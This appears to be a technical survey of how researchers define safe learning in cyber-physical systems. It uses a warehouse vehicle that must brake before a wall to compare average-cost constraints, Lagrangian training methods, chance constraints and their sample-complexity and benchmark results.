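# Defining safe learning in cyber-physical systems

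## Learning controllers and why calling one safe is ambiguous

In a cyber-physical system, such as a robot, a car or a power grid, software senses and acts on physical processes. The software's controller, or policy, is the rule that maps what the system observes to what it does. Engineers used to write that rule by hand, from a model of the machine. A learning controller instead gets some or all of the rule from data or trial and error, which helps when nobody can write down a good enough model in advance. Such a controller will therefore at some point act on incomplete knowledge, near people and expensive equipment.

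Researchers therefore want the learning to be safe, but they mean different things by "safe", partly because the word is so broad. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) restricts it to the physical well-being of people, property and the environment, and sets aside privacy, fairness and the other concerns now called "AI safety". But most of the disagreement remains even when the word covers only physical harm, as the example of a very simple machine shows.

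### The control loop

A warehouse vehicle has to drive up to a wall quickly and stop before touching it. The relevant quantities are the distance $d$ to the wall, the speed $v$, and the deceleration $a$ under full braking. Sensors measure $d$ and $v$, but the vehicle has no direct reading of $a$, which depends on the friction of the floor. The floor may be dry, dusty or wet.

Many times a second, the software reads the state of the system, here $x = (d, v)$, and the policy $\pi$ picks an action $u$, here a command to the motor or the brakes. The physical world then moves to a new state, and the loop starts again. Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Learning in Robotics*, write this as

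$$x_{k+1} = f(x_k, u_k, w_k), \qquad u_k = \pi(x_k),$$

where $k$ counts the time steps. The function $f$ stands for the dynamics, the way in which the state changes in response to actions. The term $w_k$ is the disturbance, a random influence that the controller does not choose, such as a patch of oil under one wheel. One complete sequence of states and actions, from start to stop, is a run.

Brunke and colleagues split $f$ into a part that the designers know beforehand and a part that the system has to learn from data. For the vehicle, the designers know that the distance shrinks by roughly $v\,\Delta t$ during a short time step $\Delta t$, whatever the floor is like. Full braking reduces the speed by $a\,\Delta t$, but nobody knows $a$ exactly, so the system has to learn it.

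### How a controller learns

Most work on learning controllers uses reinforcement learning, in which the learner (the "agent") tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its policy to collect more of it. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez, 2024) recommends the method for problems where the goal is obvious but the way to reach it is not. The standard mathematical setting is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, a function $P$ that gives the probability of each next state, a reward function $r$, a distribution over starting states, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. In machine-learning notation, $P$ carries the same information that control theorists express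 with the dynamics $f$ and the disturbance.

The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected return, the discounted sum of rewards over a run:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[\,r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \cdots\big].$$

Here $r_0$, $r_1$ and so on are the rewards at successive time steps, and $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ is the average over the runs that the policy $\pi$ produces. A designer might give the vehicle a reward of −1 for every time step before it stops near the wall, and −100 for hitting it. The crash penalty is simply added to the other rewards, so if braking late saves enough time on enough runs, the policy with the highest expected return may be one that sometimes crashes. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) points out that the standard objective of maximising expected return does not, by itself, account for whether the decisions along the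 way are safe or what harm exploration may cause.

Exploration makes learning dangerous. An agent that only repeats what has worked so far never finds anything better, so learning algorithms add some randomness. A common rule, $\varepsilon$-greedy, takes the action that currently looks best most of the time and a random action with a small probability $\varepsilon$. García and Fernández (2015), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, point out that most such rules ignore the risk of the actions they try. This problem is acute for the vehicle, since the direct way to find its latest safe braking point is to try braking late.

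How much this matters depends on where the experience comes from. *Structure in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mohan, Zhang and Lindauer, 2023) distinguishes model-free methods, which learn the policy directly from experience, from model-based methods, which use a model of the dynamics to plan or to generate simulated runs. A vehicle with a good estimate of $a$ could practise braking in simulation. But it needs that estimate first, and García and Fernández warn that exploring aggressively to build an accurate model can itself end in catastrophe.

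Engineers can also write the model themselves and train in a simulator, where crashes do no physical damage. This is almost necessary for two-legged robots. According to *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion* (2025), a stable gait typically takes tens of millions of interactions, which would mean months of continuous operation, wear and falls on the physical robot. But no simulator matches reality exactly, and *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025) warns that moving a policy from simulation to hardware can endanger the robot, its surroundings and anyone nearby. Learning can also exploit the simulator's errors, because it reinforces whatever behaviour earns reward. *The Open Ant* (2026) reports that in early experiments with a legged research robot, a policy earned high reward in simulation with a behaviour that the physical robot could not reproduce.

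A third source is recorded data. Kang, Koutsopoulos and colleagues (2026) propose using it in *Hi-CoLA* for buses that follow a fixed route but may leave it to pick up passengers on request. Their method reweights runs recorded under the existing policy to estimate how a new policy would have done. If the new policy would choose a certain detour twice as often as the old one, a recorded run with that detour counts double. The estimate doesn't require trying the new policy on the road. But the records contain few examples of actions that the old policy rarely took. Kang and colleagues name this mismatch between the data and the new policy, and the unreliable estimates it produces, as a central difficulty of learning from fixed data.

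Finally, the system can learn on the physical machine, often after starting in simulation. This is no longer rare. *What Matters for Simulation-to-Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots* (As, Tirumala and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 100 real-world training runs on three kinds of robot and identifies design choices that made learning stable across all of them. Learning on hardware removes the simulator's errors but brings back the risk of physical damage. For example, the robot in *The Open Ant* gradually wore holes in its feet while it learned.

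Training is the phase in which the policy changes to improve, and deployment is the use of the system for its real task. The two can overlap. Kang and colleagues intend their buses to run the current policy in service, log the results, use them to train a better policy, then put that policy into service and repeat the process.

### Constraints, violations and failure

Designers must state what a system must not do before they can say anything precise about its safety. A constraint is a condition that the system's states or actions must meet, and a violation is a breach of that condition. Brunke and colleagues give staying in lane as an example of a constraint on a car's state, and a motor's limits as an example of a constraint on inputs. A warehouse could impose a speed limit near people and a ban on touching the wall.

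The failure set collects the states that the system must never enter. *Safety with Agency* (2025), which deals with computer assistance for racing drivers, defines it through a margin function $g$:

$$\mathcal{F} = \{x \mid g(x) < 0\}.$$

For a race car, $\mathcal{F}$ contains the states in which the car is off the track or in contact with another vehicle. For the warehouse vehicle, the distance $d$ can serve as the margin, and the failure set is every state with $d \le 0$ (counting bare contact as failure). A vehicle ten centimetres from the wall at full speed is not in the failure set, but it is safe under some of the definitions below and unsafe under others.

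### What researchers have meant by "safe"

The most influential definition in the field comes from a 2015 survey by García and Fernández. It defines safe reinforcement learning as learning policies that maximize expected return in problems that also require acceptable performance "and/or" obedience to safety constraints "during the learning and/or deployment processes". Each "and/or" can mean either option or both, so the definition has nine possible readings. At one extreme, a controller only has to perform acceptably once deployed, with no limit on the damage it does in training. At the other, it must perform acceptably and respect its safety constraints throughout both training and deployment.

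García and Fernández were surveying a divided literature, and their wording let all of it in. They found that most methods which change the quantity to be maximised aimed only at a safe policy at the end of learning, while most methods that change the exploration process tried to keep the learning itself out of danger. Recent work is still spread out in the same way:

- Brunke and colleagues want safety both for the final policy and during learning.
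- *SafeAdapt* (2026) calls a policy safe if, with its random exploration switched off, it picks a safe action in every state where an unsafe one is available. The definition sets no condition on the actions tried in training.
- *SafeExplorer* (2026) has the opposite aim. Its method reduces a robot's falls during training and leaves the range of possible final policies as it was. The experiments all took place in simulation.

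Even restatements of the 2015 definition can change it. Kang and colleagues summarise it as asking for safety "during both the learning and deployment phases", thereby taking the second "and/or" to mean "and", the strictest reading. They then use a different definition in their own work. The designers choose a baseline level of performance $\rho_-$ and a small probability $\delta$, and the algorithm must have at most a probability $\delta$ of returning a policy whose average performance is below $\rho_-$. Kang and colleagues measure the performance of their buses by the number of passengers served, so a "safe" update is one that is unlikely to serve fewer passengers on average than the baseline. This guarantee is useful to a bus company but does not cover collisions.

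Safety is ambiguous both in when it has to hold and in which quantity measures danger. García and Fernández show that the choice of quantity can decide which policy counts as safe. In an example they take from Heger, two policies have expected returns of $311 + 2\gamma$ and $310 + 2\gamma$, so the first is slightly better under the usual objective. In the worst case, the first policy's return is only $44 + 2\gamma$, while the second's is still $310 + 2\gamma$. Someone who wants protection against rare bad outcomes would choose the second.

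A second example comes from Geibel and Wysotzki. An agent moves on a grid and slips in a wrong direction with probability 0.21. It receives a reward of 1 for reaching a goal and 0 otherwise, and entering a dangerous square ends the run with no penalty. A policy that heads for the dangerous squares as fast as possible has no higher variance in its return than one that heads for the goals, and the worst-case return is the same for all policies. Researchers have used both variance and worst-case return as measures of risk, but neither can identify the policy that seeks danger here, because both are computed from a reward that doesn't account for danger.

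Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez went through the published definitions and found roughly four meanings of safe reinforcement learning:

1. Consistent performance: the agent does well under varied conditions.
2. Maintaining safety constraints: the agent keeps to limits that the system defines.
3. Alignment with the true objective: the reward expresses what people actually want from the task.
4. Accepting human intervention: people can interrupt or stop the system.

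Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez place García and Fernández's definition under both consistent performance and constraints, and most of the other definitions they quote under constraints alone. A controller can easily be safe in one sense but not in another. A vehicle that bumps the wall at the same gentle speed on every floor performs consistently but violates its constraint on every run. One that always stops in time satisfies the constraint, but it may still fail to respond to its emergency stop button. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez do not think that a stop button makes an agent safe on its own, though they consider it mandatory in any real application. Their proposed definition repeats García and Fernández's wording and adds a correct objective and a mechanism for intervention. It is therefore broader, but it keeps both uses of "and/or".

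In February 2025, the US National Science Foundation's programme on safe learning-enabled systems brought its investigators together with other researchers at the University of Pennsylvania. The workshop's report, *Science of Safe AI* (2025), similarly concludes that safety has no single concise definition, and sorts the definitions participants raised into three groups. Safety with respect to system states covers explicit rules (a quadrotor does not hit the ceiling), broad rules (bad things do not happen), and empirical measures such as miles driven without an accident. Safety with respect to adversaries means resilience to deliberate interference. Safety with respect to people requires a system to be able to communicate its expected behaviour and its limits. A system that meets the other definitions might still seem unsafe to the people around it.

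The participants did agree that safety depends on context. A robot that spills water does less harm in a laboratory than in the home of someone who needs assistance. A decision-making fault shared by a fleet of vehicles is worse than one bad driver.

The two lists differ. The workshop has a separate group for adversaries, but the four meanings do not, and Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez put a definition that mentions attacks in the constraints category. A reward that misses its purpose is one of the four meanings but has no group at the workshop. It seems unlikely that either list is complete.

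### The definitions in technical use

Researchers who build or certify controllers need something narrower than these broad meanings. Applied to the warehouse vehicle, the main definitions are as follows.

- The vehicle is safe if some cost, such as the number of wall contacts per run, stays under a limit on average; the usual model is the constrained Markov decision process, which adds costs with limits to the reward.
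- The vehicle is safe if the probability that a run contains any violation at all is below a stated level.
- The vehicle is safe if it always has some action available that lets it keep avoiding the wall from then on, a condition that *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) distinguishes from merely satisfying the constraints at the moment.
- The vehicle explores safely if it gathers new information about the floor without violations or irreversible mistakes on the way.
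- The trained vehicle is safe if it behaves well in deployment, including on floors that differ from those it met in training.
- The vehicle is safe if its risk, which the National Academies define as a function of how often harm occurs and how severe it is, lies below the level that society tolerates.
- The vehicle is safe against an attacker if it still keeps its constraints when someone deliberately interferes with what it senses or does.

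## Safety as a limit on average cost

### The constrained Markov decision process

One of the most popular formal definitions of safe reinforcement learning treats harm as an expense and sets a budget for it. The designers keep the reward for the task and add a separate cost for the harm. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, write the resulting constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) as an ordinary Markov decision process with a cost function $c$, a discount factor $\gamma_c$ for costs, and a threshold $\xi$. The problem is then

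$$\max_\pi J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) \le \xi, \qquad J_c(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{h=0}^{H} \gamma_c^h \, c(s_h, a_h)\Big].$$

Here $J_r(\pi)$ is the expected return, as before, and $J_c(\pi)$ is the same average with costs in place of rewards. A policy is safe if $J_c(\pi)$ is at most $\xi$.

Suppose each contact between the warehouse vehicle and the wall has a cost of 1, $\xi = 0.1$, and there is no discounting. The vehicle is safe if it averages at most one contact in ten runs. This limit is more direct than the crash penalty of −100 in the earlier example, because it is hard to know in advance how many crashes will occur under a given penalty.

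The definition makes most sense for harms that add up, such as energy use or brake wear. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs* (Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári, 2022) gives the example of a wireless sensor network with a limit on average power consumption. A sensor that uses too much power on Monday can make up for it by using less on Tuesday, because battery life depends on the total.

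The theory is also mature, thanks largely to Eitan Altman's 1999 book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*. Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints*, draw on it for the result that a policy that looks only at the current state can do as well as one that uses the whole history of the run. The best policy may have to randomise, though, which is never necessary without the constraint. If late braking saves time but causes an average of 0.3 contacts per run, and early braking causes none, the vehicle can brake late on a random third of its runs and average exactly 0.1 contacts per run, which is its limit.

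### Learning with a price on cost

Ordinary learning algorithms can also be used with a CMDP. As Wachi and colleagues point out, the averages for reward and cost have the same form, so if both use the same discount factor, $J_r(\pi) - \lambda J_c(\pi)$ is the expected return for the combined reward $r - \lambda c$. Any standard algorithm can therefore learn with a fixed weight $\lambda$ on cost, but the right weight still has to be found.

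Lagrangian methods do this by solving

$$\max_\pi \min_{\lambda \ge 0} \; J_r(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_c(\pi) - \xi\big).$$

If a policy exceeds the limit, the bracket is positive and a large enough $\lambda$ makes the expression arbitrarily low, so the policy cannot be the maximum. If it stays under the limit, the minimum is at $\lambda = 0$ and only the reward counts. Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024), in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, cite a 2019 proof that CMDPs have "strong duality", which means that swapping the maximum and minimum doesn't change the solution's value. This justifies searching for the policy and $\lambda$ together.

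In practice, training repeats these steps:

1. Run the current policy for a batch of runs and measure the average cost.
2. Change the price according to how far that cost is from the limit. OmniSafe's *Lagrangian Methods*, a page in the documentation of a software library, gives the rule $\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(\lambda + \eta\,(J_c(\pi) - \xi),\, 0\big)$, where $\eta$ is a learning rate.
3. Improve the policy with respect to the reward $r - \lambda c$.

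With $\eta = 20$, the vehicle's penalty per contact starts at 0. If the first batch averages 0.6 contacts per run, the penalty rises to 10. If the second averages 0.4, it rises to 16, so one contact counts as much as 16 time steps of delay. If the vehicle then brakes earlier and averages 0.05, the penalty falls to 15.

The penalty weight depends on all the past excesses, so it is still high when the cost first drops below the limit. The vehicle becomes too cautious, the weight falls, and contacts begin again. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, trace violations during training to these oscillations. In control terms, the standard rule is an integral controller, which responds only to the accumulated error. To damp the oscillations, they add a term for the present excess and another for how fast the cost is changing.

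*Constrained policy optimization* (CPO) tries to meet the limit at every update, rather than adjusting a penalty over many batches. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) explains that each update considers only policies close to the current one (the "trust region") and picks the one with the best estimated reward among those whose estimated cost meets the limit. The policies must be close because the data all come from the current policy and provide little information about very different ones. The method's original paper, *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017), proves a worst-case bound on how far an update can exceed the limit, which guarantees only that the limit is approximately met. An earlier version of the update in the same paper has a stronger guarantee, but its steps are too small to be practical.

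### What an average permits

An acceptable average is compatible with some very harmful runs. Castellano and colleagues show this with an agent that has only two actions. Going left earns a unit of reward, does a unit of damage and leaves the agent where it was, while going right ends the run. If the average damage may be at most $c$, the best policy without memory goes left with probability $p = c/(1+c)$ each time. The agent suffers at least $n$ units of damage if it goes left $n$ times in a row, so

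$$\Pr(\text{damage} \ge n) = p^n, \qquad \mathbb{E}[\text{damage}] = \frac{p}{1-p} = c.$$

With $c = 5$, the agent goes left with probability 5/6. One run in six does no damage, but about 2.6% of runs do damage of at least 20, which is four times the limit, since $(5/6)^{20} \approx 0.026$. The policy still satisfies the definition because its average damage is exactly 5.

An alternative policy is to go left five times and then right. It has the same average reward and damage, but no run exceeds five units of damage. The two policies are equally good under the CMDP, so it gives no reason to prefer the second. The second policy has to remember how much damage has already happened. Without memory, an agent that has taken 19 units of damage is exactly as likely to take another as it was at the start. Castellano and colleagues therefore give the agent a count of its remaining budget and require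 every run to stay within that budget with probability one, which is a different definition of safety.

### Error cancellation during training

The average in the CMDP is over the possible runs of one policy. Many guarantees for learning algorithms take a second average, over the successive policies that the algorithm tries. If $\pi_k$ is the policy in training run $k$, the usual guarantee limits the first of these two sums, and a stricter one limits the second:

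$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} \big(J_c(\pi_k) - \xi\big), \qquad\qquad \sum_{k=1}^{K} \max\big(J_c(\pi_k) - \xi,\; 0\big).$$

In the first sum, overly cautious policies contribute negative terms that offset the violations, an effect called error cancellation. If the vehicle alternates between a policy that averages 0.2 contacts and one that averages none, the first sum over 1,000 runs is zero, even though the policy is unsafe in half of them. The second sum is 50. Müller and colleagues object that driving too carefully on the next run does not undo a crash into a wall.

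Müller and colleagues also tested the standard Lagrangian method on a small random CMDP with five states, five actions and five steps per run. The method kept violating the constraint throughout training, although runs below the limit largely cancelled these violations in the sum. They then added terms that favour randomness in the policy and shrink the Lagrange multiplier a little at every update, which damped the oscillations. They proved that with these terms the stricter sum, in which safe runs don't offset violations, grows no faster than about $K^{0.93}$. This was the first such result for an efficient algorithm that updates the policy and multiplier together.

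A bound of that kind means that the fraction of training runs with a sizeable violation goes to zero, but very slowly. Ignoring constants and logarithms, halving the bound on that fraction takes more than ten thousand times as many runs. Behaviour in simulation was much better than the theory guarantees, with settings chosen by experiment.

Later work has improved the bounds considerably. *Optimal Strong Regret and Violation in Constrained MDPs via Policy Optimization* (2024) reaches a rate of $\sqrt{K}$, at which four times as many runs are enough to halve the fraction. Zuo, Wang and He (2026), in *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs*, keep the total violation nearly constant however long training lasts. Their algorithm, FlexDOME, aims for a stricter limit than the real one and relaxes it as the estimates improve. As a result, it approaches the best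 reward more slowly, with a total shortfall that can grow as $K^{5/6}$. In tests on random CMDPs with 20 states, FlexDOME stayed close to zero violation while the older methods oscillated. However, Zuo and colleagues scaled the safety margin down by a factor of $10^{-5}$ for these tests because the theoretical margin was too conservative, so the tests give little evidence of how the algorithm would perform with the margin that the proof requires.

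*Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection* (2026) gives similar guarantees for choosing repeatedly among ready-made controllers. Its bound on violations does not depend on how much room the constraint leaves, but its bound on lost reward gets worse as that room shrinks.

The stricter sum still uses the first average, the expected cost of each policy. The agent that goes left with probability 5/6 therefore adds nothing to the sum, even in runs where it takes 20 units of damage.

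### What a strict limit costs in data

It also matters whether the final policy must meet the limit exactly or only nearly. Vaswani and colleagues call these strict and relaxed feasibility. In both cases the policy's reward must be within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible. Under relaxed feasibility its average cost may also exceed the limit by $\varepsilon$, while under strict feasibility it may not exceed the limit at all. For a problem with $S$ states and $A$ actions, and a simulator that the learner can query at any state, the number of samples needed is roughly

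$$\text{relaxed:}\;\; \frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^3 \varepsilon^2}, \qquad\qquad \text{strict:}\;\; \frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^5 \zeta^2 \varepsilon^2},$$

leaving out constants and logarithms. The relaxed figure is the same as for learning with no constraint. In the strict one, $\zeta$ is the Slater constant, the largest amount by which any policy can stay below the limit. Vaswani and colleagues prove a matching lower bound for the strict case, so in the worst case no cleverer algorithm could avoid the extra samples.

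The $\zeta^2$ arises because the learner only has estimates of cost. To be sure of meeting the real limit, it has to aim for one that is stricter by some margin. Zuo and colleagues show that the reward lost this way is at most proportional to the margin divided by the slack $\zeta$, so keeping the loss below $\varepsilon$ requires a margin of about $\varepsilon\zeta$. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (2025) uses a margin of $\varepsilon\zeta/32$ for systems that run without end. The estimates must then be accurate to within the margin. Since sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, this requires on the order of $1/(\varepsilon\zeta)^2$ samples.

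*Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Li and Yang, 2026) gives comparable results for a learner that has no simulator and must collect its data by acting. For runs of $H$ steps, its bound on the data needed for strict feasibility is $H^2/\zeta^2$ times the one for relaxed feasibility. The slack $\zeta$ can never be larger than the budget, so for the vehicle it is at most 0.1. With runs of 100 steps, the ratio is at least a million. This ratio compares worst-case bounds and does not predict how much data a real robot would need, but it shows that the tight budgets one would want for serious harm require the most data to guarantee. A budget of zero leaves no slack, so the strict bound no longer applies.

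Even "zero violation" here refers to an average. The algorithm of Vaswani and colleagues returns a mixture that picks one of the policies from training at random, and some of those policies may exceed the limit on their own.

### Benchmark results

Most practical tests of this definition use simulated robots. Safety Gym, released in 2019, established the usual format, in which a robot moves to a goal among hazards and incurs costs for unsafe behaviour. In *Safe Policy Optimization with Local Generalized Linear Function Approximations* (2021), CPO and two Lagrangian methods all took unsafe actions while learning such a task. The paper's own method took none, but it relied on dividing the world into a 50 × 50 grid.

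*Saute RL* (2022) is more informative because it reports the spread of costs as well as the mean. These are its safety costs during training for a simulated car that drives to a goal:

| Method | Mean cost | 90% of runs at or below | 99% of runs at or below |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 19.88 | 52.00 | 68.02 |
| CPO | 16.75 | 53.00 | 73.00 |
| Lagrangian | 16.65 | 51.00 | 64.07 |
| Lagrangian with the extra terms of Stooke and colleagues | 13.72 | 48.00 | 83.00 |
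| Sauté (policy observes its remaining budget) | 0.22 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The fourth method has a clearly lower mean than learning with no constraint, but its worst 1% of runs are worse. This is the problem from the two-action example, here in a robotics task. There was also no significant difference between the two Lagrangian versions after much tuning, which is less encouraging than the results of Stooke and colleagues.

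Two larger benchmarks followed. *GUARD* (2023) found Lagrangian methods the most effective for safety overall, while CPO-type methods traded safety for high rewards, especially in complex tasks. *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023) shows that improving safety can reduce reward. In one task, where two agents jointly control a four-legged robot with a speed constraint, a Lagrangian method cut the average cost from 894 to 0, but the reward also fell from about 4,260 to 2,423.

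Recent results suggest that Lagrangian methods remain the standard choice and still need careful tuning. *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (2025) describes them as dominant among methods that learn without a model. Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, tested them on eight tasks and found performance highly sensitive to the weight on cost. The right scale for that weight also varies from task to task. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) raised the weight in steps to find the highest value that kept the average return above 75% of the return with no weight on cost. That value was 1 in a simple grid world, 10 for a simulated car and 30 for a simulated four-legged robot.

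The choice of learning algorithm also matters. *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares methods that learn from recorded data. On a running task, one Lagrangian baseline had a reward of 0.79 and a safety cost of 5.52, while another had a reward of 0.07 and a cost of 0.12. The paper's method had a reward of 0.78 and a cost of 0.77.

Better rules for adjusting the Lagrange multiplier, which sets the weight on cost, help. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) presents a method that estimates disturbances to the cost and compensates for them. It reports up to 74% fewer violations and up to 67% lower average cost. These self-reported figures come entirely from simulation.

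### Open challenges

Someone has to choose the threshold, and the mathematics provides little guidance. Even with a budget of 0.1 contacts per run, a fleet that makes 1,000 runs a day could hit a wall 100 times a day. Discounting makes the budget harder to interpret. With $\gamma_c = 0.99$, a contact 100 steps into the run counts as only 0.37 of a contact, so the budget no longer limits the actual number of contacts. Spoor and colleagues found that the choice of limit also affects how the methods compare. FlexDOME can estimate an unknown threshold from noisy observations, but only if a correct threshold already exists.

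Rare, severe harm is difficult to handle because the definition puts every kind of harm on one scale. Suppose hitting a person has a cost of 10,000, touching the wall has a cost of 1, and a policy hits a person once in 10,000 runs on average. These accidents add 1 to the average cost, ten times the vehicle's limit, so the definition correctly rules the policy out. But a batch of 1,000 runs has about a 90% chance of containing no such accident. If there are no wall contacts either, the measured cost is zero, and the Lagrangian rule lowers the Lagrange multiplier or leaves it at zero. In the other 10% of batches, the measured cost is at least 10 and the multiplier rises sharply. Averages over ordinary amounts of data are therefore a poor guide to events this rare, whatever cost the designers assign to them.

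Violations that occur before the policy converges matter most when the system learns on the physical machine. Müller and colleagues note that an agent in an unknown CMDP cannot avoid them without further assumptions, because it must try an action at least once to learn that it is unsafe. Liu and colleagues mention earlier work that assumes a known safe action in every state, or a known safe policy together with its true cost. This is a modest assumption for the warehouse vehicle, since its designers could start it off braking as if every floor were wet. Exploring beyond that initial behaviour without any violations requires a different definition of safety.

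## Safety as a limit on the chance of any violation

### Three levels of safety

Brunke and colleagues rank safety guarantees in three levels, and a limit on average cost belongs to the lowest. They write each constraint as a function $c^j_k(x_k, u_k, w_k)$, which is zero or negative when the system meets constraint $j$ at step $k$. If the warehouse vehicle has to stay 5 cm from the wall, the function is $0.05 - d$, with $d$ in metres. The levels are:

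- Level I, constraints encouraged. The designers allow an excess, $c^j_k \le \epsilon_j$, and penalise $\epsilon_j$ in the objective. Alternatively, they limit only the expected total over a run, $\mathbb{E}\big[\sum_k c^j_k\big] \le \xi_j$, as in a CMDP.
- Level II, constraints met with a stated probability: $\Pr\big(c^j_k \le 0\big) \ge p_j$ for every step $k$ and every constraint $j$.
- Level III, constraints always met: $c^j_k \le 0$ for every step and every constraint.

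Setting $p_j = 1$ turns Level II into Level III. Real systems often mix the levels. For example, a motor's limits are typically hard constraints, while a constraint on the state may be soft.

### The case for judging whole runs

Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues (2019), in *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration and Reinforcement Learning*, object that a limit on expected cost still permits arbitrarily large and frequent violations. This is slightly too strong when costs cannot be negative. If the expected cost is at most $\xi$, the chance of a cost of at least $n$ is at most $\xi/n$, so very large costs can't also be frequent.

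But even rare violations are unacceptable where a single one can end the mission. Wachi, Hashimoto and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of Mars rovers, whose engineers want safety with high probability and would gain little from safety on average. *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2023) therefore applies the requirement to the run as a whole. Ideally every run would stay out of the failure set $\mathcal{F}$, but the paper treats this as too ambitious and settles for

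$$\Pr\big(x_k \notin \mathcal{F} \text{ for all } k = 0, \dots, T\big) \ge 1 - \delta.$$

This is a joint chance constraint, "joint" because one probability covers all the steps together. One weakness compared with average cost is that it ignores severity. A light touch and a full-speed crash each count as one failed run, and further contacts in the same run make no difference.

### Per-step and whole-run probability

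Level II sets a probability for each step separately, which can be much weaker than it sounds. Suppose each step is safe with probability 0.999 and the steps are independent. The chance of getting through 1,000 steps without a violation is

$$0.999^{1000} \approx 0.37.$$

For a robot that makes 50 decisions a second, 1,000 steps last 20 seconds. To have a 99% chance of staying safe throughout, it would need a probability of about 0.99999 of staying safe at each step.

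If violations at different steps are not independent, a per-step safety probability of 0.999 is compatible with almost any probability that a whole run is safe. For example, 99.9% of runs are safe if one run in 1,000 is on a wet floor, where every step is a violation, and the other runs have no violations. But if every run has 1,000 steps and contains exactly one violation, at a random step, then no run is safe, even though each step is still safe with probability 0.999.

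### Safety over unlimited time

Koller and colleagues remove the time limit altogether. With $\mathcal{X}$ as the set of allowed states and $\mathcal{U}$ as the set of allowed actions, they call a system $\delta$-safe under a controller $\pi$ if

$$\Pr\big(x_t \in \mathcal{X} \text{ and } \pi(x_t) \in \mathcal{U} \text{ for all } t \in \mathbb{N}\big) \ge 1 - \delta.$$

They contrast this with chance-constrained control, which usually bounds the probability of a collision at each time $t$. Their bound doesn't get worse the longer the system operates.

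This guarantee can hold over unlimited time because the system has no random disturbance. A disturbance that added even a tiny risk at each step would eventually make failure nearly certain. Here the dynamics are fixed, and the uncertainty comes from the controller's incomplete knowledge of them. The controller starts from a known model and learns the model's error from noisy observations, with a confidence interval around each estimate. With probability at least $1 - \delta$, all the intervals the controller uses contain the true values.

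Suppose the vehicle's data give a 99% confidence interval of 2 to 3 m/s² for its deceleration on a uniform floor. If the interval is right and the vehicle always brakes early enough to stop in time at 2 m/s², it will never hit the wall. The 1% is the chance that the interval is wrong, in which case the vehicle might hit the wall on every run.

"Safe with 99% probability" can mean that one run in 100 fails, or that there is one chance in 100 that the controller's knowledge is wrong. A third meaning appears in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Its theorem guarantees, with high probability over the randomness of learning, that the expected cost of every policy used in training stays within the limit.

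### How seven formulations are related

The survey by Wachi and colleagues compares seven common ways to write a safety constraint. In the table, $c_h$ is the cost at step $h$, and $\mathbb{1}_h$ is 1 if the state at that step is unsafe and 0 otherwise.

| Formulation | Condition |
|---|---|
| Expected total cost | $\mathbb{E}\big[\sum_h \gamma_c^h c_h\big] \le \xi$ |
| Expected visits to unsafe states | $\mathbb{E}\big[\sum_h \gamma_c^h \mathbb{1}_h\big] \le \xi$ |
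| Joint chance constraint | $\Pr(\text{any unsafe state in the run}) \le \xi$ |
| Expected cost at each step | $\mathbb{E}[c_h] \le \xi_h$ for every $h$ |
| Almost-sure total cost | $\Pr\big(\sum_h \gamma_c^h c_h \le \xi\big) = 1$ |
| Almost-sure cost at each step, fixed limit | $\Pr(c_h \le \xi) = 1$ for every $h$ |
| Almost-sure cost at each step, changing limit | $\Pr(c_h \le \xi_h) = 1$ for every $h$ |

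"Almost surely" means with probability one. A changing limit is useful when, for example, the speed limit varies along a road.

In the survey, one formulation can be transformed into another if some choice of costs and limits makes exactly the same policies safe under both. The survey proves that the formulations based on expected total cost and expected visits can both be transformed into the one with an expected cost at each step. Similarly, the other two almost-sure formulations can be transformed into the one with a changing limit. The joint chance constraint fits into neither family, and the survey finds only a conservative approximation for it, which is a stricter condition that guarantees the original is met.

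### From a total budget to a limit at each step

The proofs depend on keeping track of the remaining budget $\eta_h$, a technique known as state augmentation because it adds the budget to the state. The budget starts at $\eta_0 = \xi$ and changes after each step by

$$\eta_{h+1} = \frac{\eta_h - c_h}{\gamma_c}.$$

We divide by $\gamma_c$ because later costs count for less, so the same budget covers more of them. Costs are never negative, so once the budget falls below zero it stays there. The total therefore stays within the limit exactly when $c_h \le \eta_h$ at every step. For example, if the vehicle may touch the wall three times per run and costs are not discounted, its budget starts at 3 and drops by 1 with each contact. Once the budget reaches 0, any further contact breaks the limit for that step.

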